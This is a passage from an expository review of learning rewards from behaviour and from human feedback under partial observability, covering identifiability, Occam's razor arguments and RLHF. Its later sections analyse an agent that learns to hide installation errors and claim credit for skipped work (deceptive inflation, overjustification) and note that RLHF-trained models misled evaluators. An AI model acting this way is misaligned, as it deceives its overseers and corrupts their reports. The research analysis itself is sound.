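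All this assumes that the expert knows how the world works. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that we can infer payoffs from choices only by making assumptions about things such as what the chooser knows. If the model leaves out a relevant state, the reward it learns can reflect the chooser's beliefs about that state as well as their preferences.

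Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choices. The expected reward of an action is Σ b(s) R(s, a), which does not change if we multiply the rewards in each state by some positive number and divide the belief in that state by the same number. For example, a listener who is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left would choose the same way if she thought the two sides equally likely but valued everything 1.7 times as much when the tiger was on the left and 0.3 times as much when it was on the right.

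To separate beliefs from preferences, Savage assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. That seems reasonable for prizes behind doors but doubtful for something like health. Someone may buy little insurance against an illness because she thinks it unlikely, or because she expects to have little use for money once she is ill.

The ambiguity can remain even when that assumption holds. Suppose a round of the tiger game ends when a door opens, the discount factor is 0.75, listening gives a reward of −1 and opening the safe door gives 10. Nora thinks the sounds are 85% reliable and values meeting the tiger at −100. Tess thinks they are 70% reliable and values meeting it at −20. The last row of the table shows how an observer would expect Tess to act if he assumed she also thought the sounds were 85% reliable.

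| Listener | Opening after one sound | Listening again | Opening at a lead of two | Listening again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (85%, loss of 100) | −6.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Tess (70%, loss of 20) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Tess as the observer imagines her (85%, loss of 20) | 5.5 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Nora and Tess both wait until they have heard two more sounds from one door than from the other, then open the door with fewer sounds. They respond identically to every possible sequence of sounds, so no one could tell them apart from a record of the sounds they heard and the doors they opened, however long.

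The observer who fixes the reliability at 85% predicts that someone with a loss of 20 would open a door after one sound. Tess doesn't, so he rejects her true reward and concludes that her loss is between about 27 and 160. An observer who fixed the reliability at 70% would put the loss between about 18 and 43 for both women, and would be wrong about Nora. Both observers' models fit perfectly, so neither observer can detect his error from the fit. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem in their identification theorem by assuming that the expert knows how the hidden process produces her observations.

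Mistakes would give the observer more information. Opening a door after one sound would be worth about 9.5 less to Nora than listening again, but only 0.3 less to Tess, so under softmax choice Tess would do it far more often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) supports this with a result about experts who are still learning. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy is shrinking to zero, he can in general work out only her preferred action in each state, but if she follows the softmax rule, he can limit the error in his estimate of the whole reward function. However, following the softmax rule perfectly requires knowing the exact value of every action, which is a strange thing to assume about someone who makes mistakes.

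### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that scientists' usual practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence will not work here. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. If the sounds are really 85% reliable, Tess's distrust of them is part of her planner.

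Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that always fit:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The person always takes the largest immediate reward, and gets a reward for doing whatever the policy says.
- The person always takes the smallest immediate reward, and loses reward for doing whatever the policy says.

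Here, a description is simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Any explanation that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it. These three explanations add only a few instructions to the shortest program that generates the policy, so they are always among the simplest.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity to an explanation. If a listener competently avoids tigers, her behaviour is explained equally well by supposing that she wants to meet one and chooses as badly as possible. A helper who accepted this explanation would take her to a tiger. Observing her in more environments would not rule it out, because it would fit her behaviour there too.

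To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. They argue for this but do not prove it. A reasonable explanation has to state how strong each bias is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* later argued more simply that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does.

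Critics reply that the shortest explanation of behaviour can contain more information than the behaviour itself. We can use the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions to work out the results of experiments that nobody ran, which we can't do with a list of past events, yet those laws and conditions may be the shortest program for generating the list. Similarly, if behaviour comes from wants and imperfect reasoning, the shortest program for generating a person's behaviour may contain both. Critics add that the same argument would also count against theories in physics, since a physicist can construct an empty theory whose only law is that whatever happens happens.

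This is a good reply to the claim about length, but it does not solve the observer's problem. The shortest program is enough for predicting events, but a helper also has to decide which part of it is the reward, and it may have no natural dividing line. The reply also does little to rule out the reversed explanation, because which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and the observer cannot learn from behaviour which language to use. If reversing everything takes ten extra bits in one language, and each bit halves an explanation's probability, simplicity favours the original by about 1,000 to 1, but another language could make the reversed version shorter.

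Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. They also see promise in an early method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. If we assume only that people usually get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random, we can rule out the listener who longs to meet the tiger. But this weak assumption does not separate Nora from Tess, because both choose perfectly given what they believe.

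### Predicting an agent whose rewards are known

Knowing an agent's rewards is not enough to determine its beliefs either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an AI system's behaviour when something in its environment changes. The system always takes the action it expects to be best, and the observer sees its decisions, their results and the utility it receives. The system is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

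In the main example, the system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Among these patients, B always works and A works half the time. The system must now treat people who all have this level because they take a second drug.

The records do not establish that B is the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one, because they do not show how the other 60% would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure. All of them might recover, or none, so B's success rate could be anything from 40% to 100%, and A's from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree with every record. In one, B would work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. In the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The system might believe either model, so the observer cannot predict which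 treatment it will choose.

They prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. If z is the new blood pressure and the system knows nothing else about the patient, he can rule out A when

Pr(z and success | B) > Pr(z and success | A) + 1 − Pr(z | A)

The left side is the lowest success rate B could have, and the right side is the highest A could have. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the original patients had this blood pressure, with B still always working for them and A still working for half of them.

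The paper's other theorems show what makes prediction easier or harder:

- If the system is also right about its decisions in other environments, the limits become tighter.
- If the system learns that something will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.
- Data about the new patients can make the system more predictable, provided that the system has the data too.
- Behaviour never shows whether the system thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

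These are worst-case results because they allow the system to believe any model that fits the records. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about which variables affect which others give tighter limits. But the theorems require the observer to know what the system is maximising. If the system defines a successful treatment in its own way, and nobody knows how that definition relates to the recorded successes, the observer again cannot rule anything out.

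### What an observer can add

Researchers can sometimes infer the rewards from the rules of a game. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. Anderson and colleagues assume that a player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and that a few parameters can describe her beliefs. They can then use her choices at each score to infer how she thinks the direction of a serve affects her chance of winning. Even with rewards based on the rules, a player who was saving energy for the next game would appear to have odd beliefs.

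Knowing the rewards on one task helps an observer learn someone's preferences only if that person's beliefs carry over to another task, as they did for the *Lunar Lander* players. For instance, if the observer knew that Tess's loss was 20 and saw her wait for a lead of two, he could infer that she thought the sounds were at most about 75% reliable. He could then use that to study her choices in a different game with the same sounds.

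Another remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the expert in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. If the walker turns right after the roadworks begin, the observer can rule out that she enjoys turning left. But the proof assumes that the expert knows how each environment works. If the walker hasn't heard about the roadworks and turns left as usual, the observer will wrongly take this as confirmation that she enjoys turning left.

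Changing the payoffs has similar limits. Tess will start opening a door after one sound once the prize for the safe door rises above about 11.5, and Nora will once it rises above about 53.5. This difference separates Nora from Tess, but the test hardly separates Tess from a listener who believes the sounds are 85% accurate and has a loss of 30, since that listener would switch at about 11.6.

Changing what the expert knows is more effective. Suppose the observer replaces the sounds with a wheel with visible odds, and offers a bet that pays 10 on a safe segment and leads to the tiger on any other. If nine segments in ten are safe, the bet is worth −1 to Nora, so she refuses it, and 7 to Tess, so she accepts. The observer can vary the number of safe segments to find the probability of safety, p, at which each of them is indifferent to the bet. The loss from meeting the tiger is then 10p ÷ (1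 − p). Tess is indifferent when p is 2/3, which gives a loss of 20, and Nora when it is 10/11, which gives 100. Once the observer knows these losses, the women's choices when they hear the sounds are evidence of how far they trust their ears.

This is the best of the remedies that rely only on choices, but it still assumes that both women believe the odds on the wheel. It also requires an experiment, and an observer who has only old records, like those of the Madison buses, cannot offer the manager a bet.

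The observer could also ask them how often the sounds are right. Nora would say 85% of the time and Tess would say 70%, which would tell them apart. He can encourage careful answers by paying for accuracy. Suppose he asks Tess for the probability r that the next sound will be right, and pays her £1 minus (1 − r)² if it is and £1 minus r² if it isn't. She expects 79p if she answers 0.7, the most any answer can give her, and about 77p if she answers 0.85. The payment works only if a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the sound is right, which is Savage's assumption again.

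Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that asking people about themselves can settle the question. They cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases. This is a stronger objection to asking Tess how much she fears the tiger than to asking how often the sounds are right, because the observer can check her answer about the sounds against her predictions of them. But a listener who has simply learned to wait for a lead of two may have no figure in mind, and any number she gives may have little to do with why she waits.

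## What goes wrong when sight of the state is wrongly assumed

A wrong assumption about who sees what can cause harm in two opposite ways. A learner may copy an expert who sees more than it does and pick up habits that make sense only with the expert's information. Or people may judge a system that sees more than they do and reward it for looking good.

### Copying an expert who sees more

An expert who can see which door hides the tiger never listens, so a learner that copies her never learns to listen. Because the learner can't see the tiger, it can copy only how often she opens each door, which is half the time. It therefore opens a door at random and earns an average of −45 a round, while she earns 10.

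Inferring her rewards instead may not help, because she would make the same choices however much she minded meeting the tiger. A learner could explain all her recorded choices by concluding that meeting the tiger carries no penalty, and would then open a door at once.

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) describes an early remedy, which gives the learner information about the task as well as expert demonstrations. This information is a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter a bad cell", and the learner's policy must satisfy it with at least a given probability. The learner knows how the world works and treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as reaching the exit. It looks for a policy that meets each feature as often as the expert did. Many policies may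 do this, so the method picks the most random one to avoid assuming anything the demonstrations don't support. A learner that sees little of the state may be unable to match the expert, so the method tolerates a mismatch and raises the weight of any feature that the learner meets too rarely.

The main example is a maze of 14 cells with one exit and two bad cells. The learner sees only the walls around it, and six of the cells look the same. One expert knew which cell it was in and scored 48.22. A second saw only the walls but had some memory, and scored 47.83. Learning from the first expert instead of the second cut the learner's score by 57% if it had no memory and by 18% if it had ten memory states. When the learner was also given a rule that it must avoid the bad cells at least 90% of the time, the choice of expert made almost no difference. However, the rule is a strong hint, because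 it gives the learner part of what the expert values. The result shows that knowledge of the task can make up for poor sight, but not that demonstrations alone are enough.

### The price of missing information

Even a learner that has learned everything it can may do worse than an expert who sees the state. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, split the shortfall in two:

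J(π) − J_full = [J(π) − J_out] + [J_out − J_full]

Here J is a cost, so lower is better. J(π) is the learner's cost, J_out is the lowest cost anyone could achieve with the learner's observations, and J_full is the lowest cost for someone who sees the state. The first bracket is the learning gap, and the second is the information penalty. Better learning could close only the learning gap.

In the tiger problem with γ at 0.75, someone who always sees the tiger can expect a reward of 40, someone who has to listen for it can expect at most 1.93, and the learner who opens doors at random can expect −180. The learner falls 220 short of the person who sees the tiger. About 38 of that comes from not seeing the tiger, and the other 182 is avoidable. In the maze, the expert who saw only walls scored within 0.39 of the expert who saw everything, so limited sight made very little difference there. Most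 of the 57% drop came from learning from the wrong expert.

J_out is usually unknown, so Ouerdane and colleagues choose a policy and its cost first, then construct a task for which that policy is best. They also analyse a standard control problem with a noisy sensor, in which the best action is the controller's estimate of the state multiplied by −K. If the estimate is wrong by e, the action is wrong by Ke, which adds MK²e² to the expected cost, where M measures how costly a wrong action is. In one dimension, if the error has variance E at every step, the information penalty is therefore MK²E ÷ (1 − γ). (The paper's formula has an extra factor, apparently by mistake, but it is also proportional to E.) They did not train any learners on their partially observed tasks, so the split is a proposed way of measuring failures, with no findings about them yet.

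### Judges who see less than the system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems such as chatbots. People compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximize that reward. The people making the comparisons are the experts here, because the program tries to infer their preferences. They often see only part of what happened. For example, a chatbot's user may see its answer but not the web pages it read.

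Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences. In the usual model of RLHF, the judge sees two complete sequences of states, x and y, and prefers x with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[G(x) − G(y)]))

where G is the total reward of a sequence and a larger β means fewer mistakes. This is the softmax rule for two options. If it were true, enough comparisons would determine G up to a constant, and therefore which policies are best.

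Lang and colleagues instead suppose that the judge sees only observations o and forms a belief B(x | o) about which sequence of states produced them. The belief can be any probability distribution, whether or not she reached it by Bayes' rule. She compares expected totals, so the value she puts on what she saw is

Σₓ B(x | o) G(x)

A system that assumes the judge sees everything will treat her score as the true total for what happened. It then learns to maximise J_obs, which is how good its behaviour looks to the judge on average, instead of J, which is how good the behaviour is.

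Replacing hidden rewards with their averages was harmless in the history view because the expert's beliefs were correct for whatever policy she followed. But the judge's belief stays the same while training changes the system. She may think that half of all silent error logs conceal a failure, but all of them will if the system learns to conceal every failure and never to stop early. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if she knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, an assumption they call unrealistic.

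### Two installations

In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver on someone's computer and may then install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The judge sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with an instruction that discards error messages. A normal installation leaves a record of success or failure in the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the error.

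Suppose the judge values a success at 10, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, with stopping set at 0. The installation works half the time, and she thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. She then values a silent log at −3, so a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one. Installing with errors hidden looks worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 to her, but its true value is 2. Installing normally is worth 2.5, and she values it correctly. The agent will therefore learn to hide errors unless she is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

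A suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop, but the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The judge then values stopping at −5.4 and a normal attempt at −3.5. The agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the judge than silence.

In the other example, the task is to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so a silent log can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A success is worth 5 and a failure −1. The agent can also produce a long log that proves it succeeded, but the judge dislikes reading it, which lowers the value of a success to 4. If the judge thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success,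 the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. Otherwise it learns to produce the long log. The agent never learns to install NumPy with the normal log, however much the judge trusts a silent one, because skipping the installation produces the same log as a success without the risk of a visible failure.

| Package and chance of success | Judge's reading of a silent log | Best action (true value) | Learned by standard RLHF (apparent value, true value) | Learned when the program knows her beliefs |
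|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install normally (2.5) | Hide errors (3.5, 2.0) | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop (0) | Install normally (−3.5, −3.5) | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly (2.0) | Skip it (4.5, 0) | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly (2.0) | Produce the long log (1.5, 1.5) | Install quietly |

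### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use these examples to define two kinds of failure. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the judge overrates what happens under policy π, counting zero when she doesn't overrate it, and let E⁻(π) be the average amount by which she underrates it. They compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

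- Deceptive inflation: the judge overrates the policy more than the reference, and it looks better to her.
- Overjustification: the judge underrates the policy less than the reference, but it is truly worse.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and the long log is overjustification. Skipping NumPy in front of a trusting judge is both. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Overjustification can do harm even when the information is accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

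Their theorem covers cases in which a given sequence of states always produces the same observations. Suppose that standard RLHF selects a policy π that is not truly best, and that a truly best policy π* does not look best to the judge. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*. The reason is that the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is consists of overrating minus underrating:

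J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Policy π looks better than π* but is worse, so the difference between apparent and true value (apparent minus true) must be larger for π. This can happen only if the judge overrates π more than π* or underrates it less. If she overrates π more, π meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better than π*. If she underrates π less, π meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also worse than π*.

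The theorem describes the form the failure will take, but not how common or serious it will be. It also assumes that judges follow the softmax rule, an assumption that Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. They cite evidence from real language models in experiments by Jiaxin Wen and others, where models trained with RLHF learned to mislead their evaluators.

### What the feedback leaves open

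The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the program accounted for the judge's exact beliefs when inferring the reward. The agent then learned the best action in three of the four cases but still learned to hide errors in the other.

The judge's choices reveal only the average reward across the cases she can't tell apart. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If she thinks both cases are equally likely, the program could add 100 to the reward for success when the agent had arranged to hide errors, subtract 100 when it hadn't, and still predict exactly the same comparisons. An agent that learned from the altered reward would always hide errors.

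In general, feedback determines the total rewards only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever she sees. The change must also be one that some reward function over states can produce. Unlike reward shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best, because the agent can act on distinctions that the judge cannot see.

Sometimes the second condition removes the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, the program can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs that show the judge exactly what happened. It can then use her valuation of a silent log to work out the value of a quiet success. Lang and colleagues found that some ambiguity also remains in the case where CUDA rarely installs, and attributed the correct result there to luck. The simulation is a proof of concept with an artificial judge and three or four possible policies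 that matter, and it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with people.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

When a log omits something, a judge's view of it depends partly on what she thinks the system tends to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such beliefs affect people's stated preferences. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, but training on that preference could be disastrous if the car drives badly.

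People recruited online were randomly assigned to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of the car driving legally along the same route. In each pair, the car drove faster in one video and more cautiously in the other.

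Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 from each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. Neither the crash group nor the safe-drive group differed significantly from the control group.

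This is moderate evidence that a short video can change people's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing their beliefs. People who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, but a crash might also make someone care more about safety, whichever car is driving. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also concerns beliefs about what the car will do later, not about a hidden part of what has already happened.

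Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how such beliefs affect training. An agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and some fraction of its moves were random. Artificial judges stated preferences based on what they thought that fraction was. When half of the moves were random, agents trained with judges who knew this scored −7.36 on average, while those trained with judges who thought no moves were random scored −8.45. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. At the fourth, where one move in ten was random, judges who wrongly thought no moves were random gave better results.

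### When the program gets the beliefs wrong

The program that infers the reward can also be wrong about what the judge believes. Suppose she hears one sound from the left and knows that the sounds are 85% reliable, so she values opening the right-hand door at −6.5. If the program uses a reliability of 70%, it will treat her as only 70% sure. With the prize's value correctly set at 10, it will solve 0.7 × 10 + 0.3F = −6.5 for F, the value she places on meeting the tiger, and get −45 instead of −100. Repeating the question will not correct this error.

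Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a general result of this kind. Their program learns an approximate POMDP from data, uses it to reconstruct beliefs from each record, and fits a reward to people's comparisons of the records. They bound the error in the fitted reward by the sum of three terms:

- a statistical error, which shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of comparisons
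- an error from the reconstructed beliefs
- an error from a correction that keeps the calculation stable

More comparisons reduce only the first term of the bound. With the recommended correction, the sum of the other two terms is roughly proportional to √ε, where ε is the average error in the beliefs. Halving that sum therefore requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

Errors in beliefs could also build up over time, since each belief is calculated from the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

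(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the predictions for the next state overlap from different starting states, and κ_O measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both run from 0 to 1. For the tiger that changes rooms 40% of the time, κ_P is 0.8 and κ_O is 0.3, so the left side is 0.62 and the guarantee holds. For the tiger that moves 5% of the time, the left side is 2.79 and the guarantee does not apply, although the errors may still stay small. The guarantee therefore suits situations in which the past soon stops mattering, which excludes lasting conditions such as a disease.

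In a simulation with up to 50,000 comparisons, the error in the reward fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci added the errors in the beliefs artificially and did not test a program that had to reconstruct the beliefs itself. They also assume that people's choices follow the correct beliefs, so their result applies when the program's beliefs are wrong but not when the people's are.

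### Whether anyone can model the judge

Critics can object that a program can't allow for a judge's beliefs without knowing them, and nobody has a good way of finding them out. Lang and colleagues accept much of this. Beliefs differ from person to person, and even a perfectly rational judge would have to start with some view of which policies the system might follow. In a complex environment, people don't form beliefs about the whole state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, or training a model to predict people's beliefs, but they did not test either idea.

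They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals, as long as no ambiguity remains. Whether those errors change what the agent does depends on the case. With the judge who is 90% sure that a silent log means NumPy is installed, any guess at her level of trust leads the agent to install it quietly. The judge who is only 10% sure values a silent log at 0.5. A program that assumed she was 15% sure would calculate that a quiet success is worth 0.5 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3 instead of 5. That is less than the 4 for a success with a long log, so the agent would wrongly learn to produce the long log.

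If one video can change a judge's beliefs, as the priming study suggests, a model of those beliefs may be out of date by the next session. Her beliefs and rewards are also hard to estimate together from her comparisons, because people with different beliefs and rewards can make identical choices, as Nora and Tess did.

But a program that does not model the judge's beliefs still assumes that she knows everything that happened. In the installation examples, this is a worse guess than almost any other. The objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in any particular model of the judge, but it does not support the standard method.

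It also makes the alternatives more attractive. Developers can combine many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything. A judge could also question the system about what it did, but ensuring that it answers truthfully is an unsolved problem. When the missing facts are few and someone can list them, as with a discarded error message, showing them to the judge is easier than modelling her doubts about them.
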